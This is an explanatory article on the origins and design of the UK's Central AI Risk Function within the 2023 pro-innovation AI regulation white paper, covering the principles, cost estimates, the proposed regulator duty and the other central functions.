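# The UK Central AI Risk Function: its origins in the March 2023 AI white paper

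## The white paper and the regulator-led model

The Central AI Risk Function (CAIRF) was a team in the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) that assessed the risks of artificial intelligence across the economy. According to a written answer by the minister Saqib Bhatti on 19 February 2024 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024), the team owned the government's AI risk register, monitored the risks on it, and identified who in government should take charge of each. CAIRF grew out of one of the "central functions" that the government had proposed in March 2023. The government created DSIT in February 2023 and abolished it in July 2026, moving responsibility for AI strategy to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

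The list of central functions comes from DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper published on 29 March 2023 under Rishi Sunak's Conservative government. A white paper sets out government policy, usually inviting comment before any legislation. This one listed seven tasks that central government would perform for AI regulation as a whole, including assessing risk. In *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute divided the proposed framework into a set of principles that the government would ask existing regulators to implement and the central functions that would support that work.

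### Existing regulators, existing law

In 2023 the UK had no law written specifically for AI and no single authority responsible for it, but many existing laws applied to it. An employer whose recruitment software discriminates can breach the Equality Act 2010. A company that feeds personal data into a model has to obey data protection law, and medical device rules still apply to devices that contain AI. Lawyers working for the government found at least 18 legal frameworks that indirectly control AI, according to DSIT's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023).

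DSIT proposed to keep this arrangement and give all the regulators the same principles to work from. It did not plan to extend any regulator's remit, meaning the matters on which the regulator has legal authority to act. DSIT warned in a footnote to the white paper that any regulator trying to enforce a principle beyond its remit might face a legal challenge. Under the regulator-led model, existing regulators regulate AI, each within its own sector or field of law, with no AI regulator above them.

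The regulators still needed a shared idea of what counted as AI. DSIT avoided a legal definition and instead described two characteristics that it thought made AI hard to regulate under existing rules. Adaptivity means that a system finds patterns in data, often ones that people cannot easily discern, and may learn to draw inferences that its programmers never envisaged. This makes its results hard to explain. Autonomy means that some systems can make decisions without a human's express intent or continuing control, which makes it hard to say who is responsible. One of DSIT's examples is software that triages patients. It learns from medical records and may send its recommendation straight to the patient. If the advice is wrong, it is unclear who is liable and how the patient can get redress.

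The reasoning for this loose description comes from *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022), a policy paper from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), which then ran AI policy. DCMS thought the European Union's relatively fixed definition too coarse. It also rejected setting no boundaries at all, because businesses would not know what the rules covered and the courts might end up drawing the line case by case. It decided that central government would set out AI's core characteristics and each regulator would write its own detailed definition. Two regulators could then define AI differently, and DSIT undertook to watch for that. The looseness is tolerable because the white paper created no rule that applies to a system merely because it is AI.

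Regulators would look at how AI was used, as DSIT refused to assign risk levels to whole sectors or technologies. AI that spots superficial scratches on machinery is fairly low-risk even inside critical infrastructure, and a chatbot that sorts customer requests for a clothes shop does not need the same regulation as a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis. Regulators would also consider what would be lost by not using AI, for instance where a safety-critical industry goes without a tool that could have helped.

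*Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, an academic article, credits the sector-led approach with several novel governance initiatives that suit their contexts. Capacity is a weak point. The Institute for Government pointed out in *Artificial intelligence* that the approach relies on every regulator maintaining its own expertise and keeping pace as models become more capable.

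### The five principles

The principles build on earlier ones from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries. In DSIT's version they come to this:

- Safety, security and robustness: an AI system should work reliably and securely throughout its life, and those responsible should keep identifying, assessing and managing its risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: the people concerned should be able to find out how, when and why an organisation uses an AI system, and how the system reaches its decisions, to a degree that fits the risk.
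- Fairness: an AI system should not undermine anyone's legal rights, discriminate unfairly against individuals or create unfair market outcomes.
- Accountability and governance: there should be effective oversight of the supply and use of AI, with clear lines of accountability at every stage.
- Contestability and redress: people should be able, where appropriate, to contest an AI decision that harms them or creates a material risk of harm.

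This wording deliberately leaves a lot to the regulators. Each would decide what fairness means in its own field and would have to choose between principles when they conflict. DSIT's example of such a conflict was an algorithm whose fairness is hard to check without access to sensitive personal data.

DCMS proposed six principles in 2022, and DSIT reduced them to five in 2023 by merging safety with security. On accountability, DCMS had written that legal liability must always rest with an identifiable person, human or corporate. DSIT instead called for clear lines of accountability, and said elsewhere in the white paper that it was too soon to make decisions about liability.

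### Guidance first, perhaps a duty later

DSIT planned to issue the principles on a non-statutory basis, as government guidance that no Act of Parliament would require anyone to follow. Regulators would apply them at their own discretion, using their existing powers and resources. The principles themselves would place no new legal obligations on businesses. DSIT stated in the text of the fifth principle that the initial approach would create no new rights or new routes to redress.

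The white paper gives the example of a fictional company, Good AI Recruitment Limited, which uses AI to shortlist job applicants. Its software may discriminate against groups that employers have historically passed over, which concerns the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate. Under the framework, the government would "support and encourage" these bodies to write joint guidance on what information such a firm should provide, how it should detect bias, and how people could contest a result. A firm with this guidance would be clearer about how to proceed, but the three bodies would not have to write it.

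DSIT planned to issue the principles and some initial guidance in the first six months. By the end of the first year it would encourage key regulators to publish their own guidance, and after that it would encourage and support those that had not.

Some regulators had told the government that they lacked the statutory basis to consider the principles, and some respondents to the 2022 paper worried that nobody could enforce a voluntary scheme. In response, DSIT said it expected to introduce a legal duty on regulators to "have due regard" to the principles later. The duty would have given regulators a firmer mandate to act on the principles and required them to demonstrate that they had taken them into account. A regulator could still have concluded that its sector needed no action on one or more of them.

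DSIT would introduce the duty only after an initial period of voluntary use and when parliamentary time allowed, and it would drop the idea if monitoring showed that the voluntary scheme was working. It also left room for exemptions, for example for regulators in national security. The evidence for deciding on the duty would come from this monitoring, which was one of the new central functions that the government had yet to set up.

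DSIT waited to legislate in large part to stay flexible. The technology was moving fast, and the department wanted to learn from experience before fixing anything in law. Its officials pointed to the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They thought the Act was very hard to change so late in its negotiation.

The burden on business was the other major consideration. DSIT's impact assessment put the yearly net cost to business at £18.4 million for voluntary principles alone, £29.7 million for a duty plus central functions (its preferred option), and £834.3 million for a central AI regulator with binding requirements in line with the EU's. *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance*, which Frontier Economics produced for the government, likewise estimated that changes to sector rules would cut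 UK AI revenue by less than a central regulator would.

Much of the gap between £29.7 million and £834.3 million comes from DSIT's assumptions. For the two cheaper options, DSIT set the compliance cost per AI company at 10% of the cost under a central regulator. It also assumed that 10% of the roughly 430,000 businesses using AI would take action under its preferred option, against 40% under a central regulator. The only benefit it valued in money was the extra demand that greater trust would bring. It put no value on the harm that regulation would prevent, although it expected the central regulator to bring consumers the greatest benefits. DSIT conceded that it could not accurately estimate the impacts at that stage. It seems safe to say that a central regulator with binding rules would have cost business more, but the figures do not establish how much more, or whether the extra protection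 would have been worth it. They also include no estimate for the approach DSIT actually began with, which was to set up central functions and leave the duty for later.

DSIT also cited a review by Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, for the warning that rushed attempts to regulate AI too early could stifle innovation. But HM Government's *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (2023) attributes to industry the view that regulating too early carries the greater risk, and applies it to emerging digital technologies in general. On AI, Vallance urged speed. He saw a window of 12 to 24 months for making the UK one of the top places to build foundational AI companies, and noted that other countries were moving faster to give innovators clarity. He wanted quick guidance and a scheme for testing products under several regulators' supervision, which is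 compatible with holding off on legislation but gives less support to waiting in general.

### From a coordination layer to central functions

The 2022 policy paper proposed the same basic model with much less central coordination. DCMS promised to look for ways to help regulators work together, and it emphasised the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a voluntary body through which the regulators for competition, data protection, communications and financial conduct coordinate their digital work. The paper left open whether anything more was necessary. DSIT later described the 2022 proposal as "a small coordination layer".

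DCMS had wanted regulators to lead on identifying, assessing and prioritising risks. It argued against a single framework with a fixed, central list of risks and mitigations, because such a list would date quickly and ignore context. Eight months later, DSIT proposed a central AI risk register. This kept much of the earlier approach, since the register would support regulators' own assessments, officials would keep revising it, and it would impose no mitigations on anybody. DCMS had already seen a need for some system-wide monitoring and for horizon scanning, which means looking for developments before they require a response. But responsibility for the overall view of risk had moved to central government.

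The government held a ten-week call for views between the two papers. It closed on 26 September 2022 and drew responses from over 130 organisations and individuals, including start-ups, large technology companies, regulators, lawyers, unions and researchers. Officials also met 39 stakeholders during that period. DSIT reported that respondents strongly supported leaving regulation to the existing regulators, but also strongly wanted more central coordination than DCMS had offered, chiefly because businesses found it hard to tell which regulator was responsible for what. DSIT wrote that "many" or "some" respondents held a view but gave no counts, so it is hard to judge how many wanted more coordination.

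Respondents also largely disagreed about who should do the coordinating. Some wanted a bigger role for the DRCF, though others doubted that it was suitable or had the capacity. Some wanted a new body, perhaps a "Centre for AI Governance", to map risks across sectors. Others wanted an existing regulator to lead. DSIT chose to run the central functions from within government, at least at first.

The white paper ruled out a new AI regulator, arguing that one would bring "complexity and confusion" and probably conflict with the work of existing regulators. The same concern led it to limit the central functions, which would not replace or duplicate the regulators' work or interfere with their independence. A central team could therefore tell a regulator that a risk was serious, or that no regulator seemed responsible for it, but would have no power to make the regulator act.

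## Why a central risk role was judged necessary

The government wanted a central team to assess AI risks even though the team would have no power over regulators. DSIT argued that some AI risks fall outside every regulator's remit while others fall within several. It also argued that regulators' understanding of AI varies widely, and that none can compare the risks in its own field with those elsewhere in the economy. The department therefore decided that central government should assess risks across the whole economy. The evidence that someone needed to do this is reasonably good, but it is less clear why it had to be the government, or what an overview could achieve where regulators lacked the powers to respond to it.

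### Risks that no regulator covers

Self-driving vehicles were DSIT's clearest example of a regulatory gap. British law keeps roads safe partly by licensing human drivers, which does not work when software drives, and the department concluded that regulators could not resolve this alone. But the example is weak support for a central risk team, because a specialist government unit, the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, was already working on the problem, and the remedy was legislation. Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024, about six years after the government asked the Law Commissions, which recommend legal reforms, to review the subject.

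The case for a central risk role is stronger for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many companies can build products on the same model, so a defect in it can quickly spread to search engines, medical devices and legal services. DSIT thought such a model was unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit. The products built on it do fall within existing remits, such as those for medical devices and data protection, and by February 2024 DSIT could also point to a review of these models by the Competition and Markets Authority. But the company that trains the model may have no regulator for most of the resulting harms, even though its decisions affect every product built on it.

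DSIT also considered unlikely but very severe risks, such as biosecurity risks or an existential threat from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable work. An insurance or medical regulator has little reason to track these risks.

The wider evidence on gaps is hard to check. DSIT's impact assessment listed weaknesses in the law on individual rights, AI safety standards, transparency, human involvement, accountability and redress, but the list relied on a 2021 legal analysis by the law firm DLA Piper that the government did not publish.

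The Ada Lovelace Institute thought the gaps were larger than the government acknowledged. It pointed out that no regulator comprehensively monitors recruitment and employment, that an uneven patchwork of bodies covers policing and education, and that many activities of central government departments have no direct regulator. It was unclear who would apply the five principles in such areas.

### Overlapping remits and uneven expertise

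According to DSIT, at least 18 legal frameworks bear on AI, and together they contain over 50 Acts of Parliament. Twelve apply across the economy, including equality, contract and consumer law, and six apply to particular sectors such as financial services.

To show what this means for a business, DSIT invented a company, AI Fairness Insurance Limited, that wants to set premiums with an algorithm. The company has to consider data protection, equality and consumer law, and perhaps the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. It cannot work out how to comply, so it delays the product. In the impact assessment, DSIT noted a real overlap between the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office, which both purport to regulate discriminatory AI.

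Overlap between regulators is not always a fault, because equality law and data protection law protect people in different ways, and an insurer's algorithm might breach both. Regulators can also resolve some of the confusion among themselves. DSIT acknowledged that four health bodies already ran a joint advice service on AI, and one respondent to the 2022 call for views said that joint guidance had been very useful. Others said that confusion over which regulator was responsible for an issue was expensive and time-consuming. Their complaint is plausible, but DSIT did not estimate how much the confusion cost or how many firms it affected.

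DSIT examined the AI expertise of a small group of regulators whose remits AI was likely to affect significantly. It considered some already world-leading, while others asked for help. It identified potential gaps at many regulators, though not all, in technical knowledge, in understanding how one use of AI can fall under several sets of rules, and in knowing how AI was changing the markets they oversee. The department feared that enforcement would be inconsistent and that confident regulators would stretch their remits to fill perceived gaps, adding to the confusion.

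This is a good argument for helping the weaker regulators, but a central risk assessment is only one way to do so. DSIT also suggested a shared pool of AI experts. In February 2024, it announced £10 million to improve regulators' AI capabilities. It had earlier counted 61 regulators with potential AI risks in their remits. An equal split would give each about £164,000, enough to employ one or two people for a year. With so little money for each regulator, it makes sense to do some of the analysis once, centrally. Regulators would still need staff who could understand and apply the results.

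### Comparing risks across the economy

Even a regulator with excellent staff oversees only part of the economy. A financial regulator can rank the dangers of AI in lending, but it has no reason to compare them with those of AI in hospitals. DSIT said that a pro-innovation approach means tolerating some risk, so the government needed a way to decide which risks deserved intervention and to keep its response proportionate to how it handles other risks. This seems to be the strongest reason for a central role, because better regulators would not remove the need for it.

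AI risks are hard to rank because they have no common unit. DSIT had made an initial assessment of them against several values, including safety, fairness, privacy and prosperity. Anyone ranking them has to decide, for example, how much discrimination in lending matters compared with a small chance of a catastrophic cyberattack, which is partly a political judgement.

Many respondents in 2022, especially from industry, wanted a clear framework for managing risk, and several thought that central government or a central body should describe what counts as an "unacceptable" risk. DSIT saw a trade-off between the certainty of a single framework and the agility of leaving decisions to specialists. It offered central monitoring, which would give businesses a view of which risks mattered most, but left regulators to set the thresholds for unacceptable risk.

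### Who should hold the role

None of this shows that a government department had to provide the overview. Respondents in 2022 had proposed the DRCF, a lead regulator or a new body instead.

The DRCF already scanned for future technologies and had published papers on the benefits and harms of algorithms. But DSIT objected that it had not been set up to perform all the functions the framework needed. Its four members also did not include the medicines regulator or the equality regulator, one of the two bodies that could claim responsibility for discriminatory AI. DSIT left open whether to expand such forums later.

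A lead regulator would have brought experience, and some respondents hoped that other regulators could learn from the more advanced ones. But it would have looked at the economy from within its own remit, and DSIT's worry about dominant regulators is a fairly strong objection to it.

The proposed "Centre for AI Governance" would have avoided both problems. Besides mapping risks, it would have looked for regulatory gaps, followed technical standards and supplied training, which is close to what the government later proposed to do itself. Its main disadvantage was that it would have taken longer. In the impact assessment, DSIT explained that using existing institutions would let the framework start sooner, and that officials could learn from the early period before settling the final design. DSIT also said that running the functions itself would let it review the whole system.

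Another argument for keeping the work in government, though the department did not put it this way, is that only ministers can readily change a regulator's remit or introduce a government bill. A team that reports to ministers can propose remedies to them directly when it finds a gap.

The drawback is that DSIT was also promoting the AI industry. Its white paper aimed to make the UK an "AI superpower", and DSIT planned to check whether regulators were holding back innovation as well as whether they were controlling risk. Huw Roberts and colleagues, academics who credited the sector-led approach with several novel initiatives, warned that central government's growing emphasis on encouraging innovation by weakening checks would undermine UK AI governance. A government team may also find it awkward to rank the government's own uses of AI among the most serious risks. This matters more if the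 Ada Lovelace Institute is right that many of those uses have no direct regulator.

DSIT accepted that delivering the functions more independently might have value in the longer term. It promised to assess, at least a year after the white paper, whether an independent body would be more effective, and to report its conclusion in an updated plan for the framework. It did not say what evidence would persuade it to give up the functions.

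The 2023 consultation asked whether government was best placed to deliver the central functions. DSIT's February 2024 reply reported strong support for the framework from across society, including from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. By then, DSIT had set up the central function within government and was recruiting a team to assess risks across sectors. It also planned a steering committee of government and regulator representatives. The committee would give regulators a say in coordination but would not make the risk assessments independent of ministers.

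### The price of the functions

The March 2023 impact assessment compared three options with doing nothing. For each option, DSIT calculated a net present value, which is the benefits minus the costs over ten years, with later years given less weight.

| Option | Costs (£m) | Benefits in money (£m) | Net present value (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary principles only | 203.4 | 35.9 | -167.6 |
| Legal duty plus central functions (preferred) | 387.0 | 35.9 | -351.1 |
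| Central AI regulator with binding rules | 7,566.7 | 56.7 | -7,510.1 |

On these figures alone, the government should have done nothing, since that option scores zero. If it did act, it should have stopped at voluntary principles, because the duty and the functions add £183.5 million in costs and no monetised benefits.

The two cheaper options have the same estimated benefits because DSIT put a monetary value only on greater trust in AI, and experts judged that either option would raise trust by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Both options worked through existing regulators, and neither directly imposed new requirements or banned anything. DSIT then converted trust into sales using a figure from research on online shopping, which it rated as weak evidence. When it varied the assumptions, the benefit ranged from £4.2 million to £121.6 million, and the preferred option still had a net loss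 of £265.4 million at the top of that range.

The central functions, which included risk assessment, were cheap. DSIT estimated that they would cost £5.8 million a year, plus £2.9 million to set up. The annual figure assumed 50 full-time staff at about £106,000 each, with 10% added to allow for optimism. The department also expected the functions to save existing regulators work equivalent to 0.1% of their staff. Across 61 regulators with an assumed 300 employees each, that is about 18 posts, worth some £2.1 million a year.

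Applying the department's own growth assumptions to these figures gives a ten-year cost of about £64 million for the functions, roughly a third of the £183.5 million. Businesses account for just over half of the difference. DSIT assumed the legal duty would prompt more of them to change their practices, but admitted it had no evidence for the proportions it chose.

The white paper began with the functions but not the duty, a combination that had not been costed. The department's figures suggest that its net present value would be roughly -£210 million to -£230 million if businesses responded as they would to voluntary principles alone. The smaller loss assumes that regulators still make the savings.

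The case for the functions therefore rests on benefits that DSIT did not value in money. It rated the preferred option "medium" for reducing harm and for giving businesses clarity, and rated principles alone "low" on both. One of its illustrations of what such benefits might be worth used an estimate that workplace discrimination costs the UK economy £127 billion. If AI caused 1% of this and regulation made discriminatory outcomes 10% less likely, the gain would be roughly £100 million. Both percentages are hypothetical, and the department could not say what period the £127 billion covered because the original study was no longer accessible online.

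The supporting study, Frontier Economics' *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for AI governance* (2023), does not fill this gap. Frontier could not put a value on preventing harm, and advised the government to read its figures alongside the qualitative discussion. It also modelled a stricter version of regulation through existing regulators, in which firms had to assess all their AI systems for conformity and follow transparency rules. The white paper imposed neither requirement.

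A team that costs about £6 million a year would not have to prevent much harm to justify its cost, but it is harder to tell whether it could prevent any.

### Finding a gap without the power to close it

In the impact assessment, DSIT described what would happen if a company treated people in a way that seemed unfair but broke no existing law. The regulator could not punish the company, since the fairness principle placed no obligation on it, but would tell the government that its own powers were inadequate. Officials would then build a case for a change, perhaps to the regulator's remit, the law, or the Regulators' Code, which guides how most regulators behave. A regulator that needed new powers would have to make a separate case for them, with a new impact assessment.

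The duty would have done little to change this, since it gave regulators no new powers. DSIT listed the lack of new powers to address gaps among the option's disadvantages. It accepted some delay between a risk appearing and a law to deal with it, but thought this better than writing rigid rules too early. It also considered Parliament fast and reliable by international standards. Legislation for self-driving vehicles took six years, which suggests that the delay can be long even when the government wants the technology to succeed and knows what the problem is.

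A central team can still be useful without powers. If two regulators both have authority, the team can help them agree on who leads. If a regulator has the power to act but has not noticed a risk, a warning may be enough. But if no regulator has the necessary power, the team can only report the gap and wait for ministers to act.

The Ada Lovelace Institute recommended that the government legislate for the duty on regulators. In June 2024, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that studies extreme risks, argued that the UK had no effective system for reporting AI incidents, so DSIT might not learn of some harms. More than a year earlier, DSIT had said in the white paper that the risk function would study how other sectors record failures and near misses.

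### What became of the duty and of AI legislation

DSIT's reply of February 2024 kept the voluntary principles. The department asked several regulators to publish their strategic approach to AI by 30 April, and said it would legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do". It now accepted that every country would eventually need some mandatory measures, once governments understood the risks better. This made the central risk team's work more important, because it would help to decide when the UK was ready for a law. It also gave ministers a reason to keep waiting, since they set no date for legislation and knowledge of AI risks is never complete.

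Meanwhile, the department's interest in legislation had shifted towards developers. DSIT set out a case for binding requirements on the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Large language models had exposed the lack of such requirements a year earlier, when DSIT called specific regulatory action on them premature. A duty on existing regulators would have done little to fill this gap, because those regulators mostly oversee how models are used.

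Labour took the same direction after it won the July 2024 election. In the King's Speech that month, which set out its legislative plans, the government promised to seek appropriate legislation for developers of the most powerful models. The speech did not mention a duty on regulators. More than a year later, the government had not published a bill.

In November 2023 Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative backbench peer, tried to give the central functions a basis in law by introducing the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill. It would have created an AI Authority to look for gaps in regulators' responsibilities and monitor AI risks across the economy. Many of the Authority's tasks closely followed the white paper's central functions. The bill passed the House of Lords but fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election, and Lord Holmes reintroduced it in March 2025.

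## The central functions other than risk assessment

DSIT listed the central functions twice in the white paper, and the lists differ. The executive summary contains six functions. A box in the main text, Box 3.1, contains seven:

- monitoring and evaluation of the framework as a whole
- support for coherent implementation of the five principles
- cross-sectoral risk assessment
- support for innovators, including sandboxes
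- education and awareness
- horizon scanning
- interoperability with regulatory frameworks abroad

The summary does not list coherent implementation as a separate function. It covers part of it under monitoring and evaluation, but leaves out the central guidance for regulators. The longer list is the better guide because DSIT gave activities and a rationale for each function in it. The rationale is nearly the same for each function, that somebody has to look at the whole regulatory landscape and no single regulator can, though this is more convincing for some functions than for others.

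Nearly all respondents to the 2023 consultation wanted the functions delivered centrally, though about a third said regulators should deliver at least one of them. In its February 2024 response, DSIT described a single "central function" with eight strands, including regulator powers, ease of compliance and public trust. Horizon scanning and international work no longer had their own strands. Delivery is hard to trace because some of the functions proposed in 2023 have no direct successor.

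### Monitoring and evaluation

The government had decided to start with voluntary principles and adjust them later, so it needed to check how they were working. A central team would choose the metrics, collect the data and advise ministers on what to change, including whether to legislate. It would also help regulators evaluate their own work and would use their results.

The case for doing this centrally is good. If a firm abandons a product because three regulators give it conflicting advice, the loss may not show up in any one regulator's figures.

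DSIT wanted to know whether the framework was reducing unacceptable risks, and whether regulators were applying the principles so heavily that they held back innovation. It did not name a metric for either. It would collect data from sandboxes and from industry, regulators, civil society, academics, foreign partners and the public, including people whom consultations seldom reach. DSIT also wanted to examine whether the law placed responsibility on the right companies in the AI supply chain.

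Within a year of the white paper, DSIT was to publish a design for the monitoring framework and consult on it. The design would include "any identified thresholds or triggers for further intervention". One trigger might be a certain number of regulators reporting that they lacked the powers to apply a principle. Triggers could have been the most useful part of the design, because without them ministers can always say that the evidence is not yet strong enough. But the word "any" allowed DSIT to publish a framework with no triggers.

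In February 2024 the department was still working on the plan, and it promised a targeted consultation that spring on metrics and data sources. Most respondents had supported the general approach but wanted more detail on how it would measure success. A search turns up neither the monitoring framework nor the first evaluation report, though DSIT may have published them.

The gap matters because monitoring was meant to determine whether regulators needed a legal duty to consider the principles. By February 2024, DSIT planned to rely partly on regulators' published plans and on a review of their powers. Those sources are useful, but regulators write the plans themselves, and the plans mostly describe what they intend to do.

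### Coherent implementation of the principles

Two regulators can apply the fairness principle to the same recruitment software and reach different conclusions. DSIT expected and even encouraged some variation, since the framework was meant to fit each context. The central team would identify conflicting interpretations and work with regulators to resolve those that significantly affected innovation. It is not clear that this would include a conflict that left people in one sector less well protected but caused no problems for businesses.

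The team would write central guidance for regulators and check whether the principles remained relevant. It would also look for barriers that stopped regulators from applying them, such as a remit that was too narrow, powers that were too weak, or staff with too little experience of AI. As an example of a narrow remit, DSIT noted in a footnote that legal services regulators oversee only six "reserved" activities, so an AI system could draft wills or contracts without their oversight.

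DSIT made more visible progress on this function than on monitoring. It published initial guidance for regulators in February 2024 and planned to update it by that summer, though it is unclear whether it did. It also asked 14 regulators, including the Bank of England, the schools inspectorate Ofsted and the nuclear regulator, to publish their approach to AI by 30 April. Each was to describe the AI risks in its field, the steps it was taking, its plans for the next 12 months, and how its capabilities compared with what it needed. This gave DSIT a way to find barriers without investigating every regulator itself.

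DSIT dropped its idea of a shared pool of AI experts for regulators short of expertise, although a majority of respondents thought a pool would be the most effective remedy. Regulators had told the department that they needed tools and skills specific to their own fields, and support that respected their independence. DSIT therefore chose to spend the £10 million for building regulators' capabilities through a different scheme, intended particularly for those with the least AI expertise. This was a reasonable response, but it moved some of the work back from the centre to individual regulators.

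### Horizon scanning and how the assessments fit together

The horizon-scanning team would follow trends in AI development and bring together companies, frontier researchers and foreign partners. Some regulators already did this for their own sectors, but DSIT also wanted a central team to catch developments that cut across regulators' remits or fell between them.

Horizon scanning examines future developments in AI, including opportunities. Risk assessment examines the harms AI might cause, while monitoring and evaluation examines whether the regulatory framework is working.

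Suppose a company is about to release a foundation model (a general-purpose model that other firms can adapt) that can handle most of the legal work in a house purchase. Ideally, the horizon scanners would hear about it before release, ask what it might make possible, and alert the risk team. The risk team would work out what could go wrong, such as the model overlooking a dispute about who owns the property. It would estimate how likely and how serious such errors were, and help the regulators agree on who should respond. Once those regulators had issued guidance, the evaluators would check whether the guidance reduced errors and whether it kept useful products off the market. If the regulators had no power over the company that built the model, the evaluators could advise ministers to change the law. The risk team could also use the evaluators' findings to revise its priorities.

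In the white paper, DSIT outlined a similar division of labour for foundation models and said that the evaluators would need enough technical skill to judge how the framework affected those models. It also suggested monitoring the computing power used to train large language models, perhaps by legally requiring companies to report models above a certain size.

The boundaries between the functions were less clear in the documents than in this example. The white paper gives the job of finding regulatory gaps to the risk team in one part, to the evaluators in its discussion of self-driving vehicles, and to the horizon scanners in the executive summary. By February 2024, DSIT intended horizon scanning to "extend" the risk team's work, and planned for the risk team to also evaluate how well the government's and regulators' interventions worked. Merging the jobs requires fewer staff and makes it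 easier to share information. But people who spend most of their time on harms may give opportunities less attention, and a team that evaluates responses to its own warnings is partly judging its own work.

Other parts of government also studied future developments in AI. DSIT published a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and the Government Office for Science prepared scenarios for how AI might develop by 2030. DSIT expected to learn more from the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

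### Education and awareness

DSIT wanted to help businesses navigate the rules and to inform the public about AI regulation so that people could help monitor it. Public awareness mattered because people are unlikely to report a faulty decision about them if they do not know that an AI system made it. In 2023, the public mostly knew only about low-risk uses of AI.

The argument for central delivery is weaker here. Regulators can explain their own rules, and DSIT planned to encourage them to run awareness campaigns. A central guide would be most useful to a firm that answers to several regulators.

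Much of what followed was for businesses. In 2023 the government and techUK, a trade association, launched a collection of examples of AI assurance, or ways of measuring and communicating whether a system is trustworthy. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) planned an introduction to the subject for spring 2024, along with new guidance on using AI in recruitment. It also promised to launch AI Management Essentials by the end of that year, to set a minimum standard of good practice for companies selling AI. DSIT's *AI Management Essentials tool government response* explains that many organisations, particularly smaller ones, struggled with the existing standards, so the department condensed them into a self-assessment tool. DSIT put the tool out for consultation in November 2024, which left little time to launch it that year.

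Nearly half of respondents to the relevant consultation question thought the public should be able to find out when and how an organisation uses AI. DSIT's firmest commitment on such transparency was to require central government departments to publish information about their algorithmic tools in a standard format. The requirement did not extend to private companies.

### International interoperability

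Regulatory frameworks are interoperable if a company that complies with one country's rules can operate under another's without repeating the compliance work. Many respondents to the 2022 policy paper doubted that a flexible British approach would help companies that sell abroad. A firm selling the same software in London and Paris could make a version for each market, or a single version that meets the stricter rules. If the single version is cheaper, the firm saves no money from the lighter rules at home. Respondents warned that differences between countries could create more burdens than advantages.

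This was a serious objection to a white paper that presented flexibility as a reason to build AI in the UK. Some respondents suggested an international agreement under which the UK would admit AI systems already authorised in major foreign markets. As DSIT described it, the agreement would make foreign systems easier to sell in Britain but would not by itself open foreign markets to British ones.

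The central team would compare the UK's principles with foreign regulation and look for chances to make the two work together. This is one of the easier functions to justify centralising, because regulators can cooperate with their counterparts abroad but cannot make treaties.

DSIT hoped to rely heavily on international technical standards. Regulators would first encourage firms in every sector to follow general standards, such as those on risk management. They could then add standards on particular problems such as bias, and finally standards for a single sector such as healthcare. A company that met an international standard for its British regulator might be able to reuse the evidence abroad, if the foreign regulator accepted that standard.

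The government secured the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, which 28 countries and the European Union agreed at the November 2023 summit. It also signed a memorandum with Singapore on compatible methods of AI assurance and an accord with Japan to promote interoperability between the two countries' frameworks. Nothing in DSIT's account of these agreements would let a company use approval in one country to sell in another, so the worry about the strictest rules remained.

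More recently, the government has put international agreement ahead of a domestic AI law. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), it wants to use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to establish common safeguards first. This makes Parliament less likely to pass a law that clashes with other countries' rules, but it ties the domestic timetable to negotiations Britain does not control.

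### Support for innovators

Sir Patrick Vallance had recommended a regulatory sandbox, in which firms develop or test a product with regulators' advice or supervision. The Financial Conduct Authority had already worked with over 800 businesses through its own sandbox, which by one estimate had brought them to market 40% faster on average. DSIT wanted central government to run or commission the new sandbox so that what officials learned about obstructive rules would reach the people revising the framework.

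It considered four designs, all of which already had some precedent in the UK:

| | One regulator | Several regulators |
|---|---|---|
| **One sector** | Financial Conduct Authority sandbox | Care Quality Commission pilot on machine learning in diagnosis |
| **Several sectors** | Information Commissioner's Office sandbox | DRCF advice pilot |

DSIT preferred to begin the sandbox with one sector and several regulators. It wanted a sector with heavy investment in AI, demand for a sandbox, and regulators keen to work together. It planned to add sectors later because products such as generative AI models are used in more than one.

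In some sandboxes, firms try out products in a supervised test environment, often under relaxed rules. In others, technologists and regulatory experts advise firms over several months on how to meet the existing rules. DSIT chose advice for the first pilot because it expected quicker results, and left the test environment for later.

The first scheme to open was the DRCF's AI and Digital Hub, in April 2024. The DRCF's four members cover several sectors, so the hub was closer to the multi-sector design that DSIT had meant to reach later, although it offered advice rather than relaxed rules. In *Regulation isn't a roadblock*, Jones (2025), the DRCF's chief executive, reported that the one-year pilot's free, informal advice had helped 20 early-stage businesses. According to Whittaker, in *Cross-regulatory innovation support for AI*, the hub received 30 applications, answered only nine in full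 and gave partial help to 11. It also published eight anonymised case studies for other firms to learn from. Even so, it reached few companies, and it is unclear from these figures whether demand was low or the entry criteria were too narrow.

The Labour government then took up the option that DSIT had postponed, and from October 2025 to January 2026 officials gathered evidence on a sandbox for the whole economy. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Growth Lab* (2025) proposed "targeted regulatory modifications" for AI products that current rules hinder, with safeguards and careful monitoring. The UK government's *New blueprint for AI regulation could speed up planning approvals* ruled out modifying rules on consumer protection, safety, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property. It left open whether the government or the regulators would run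 the scheme.

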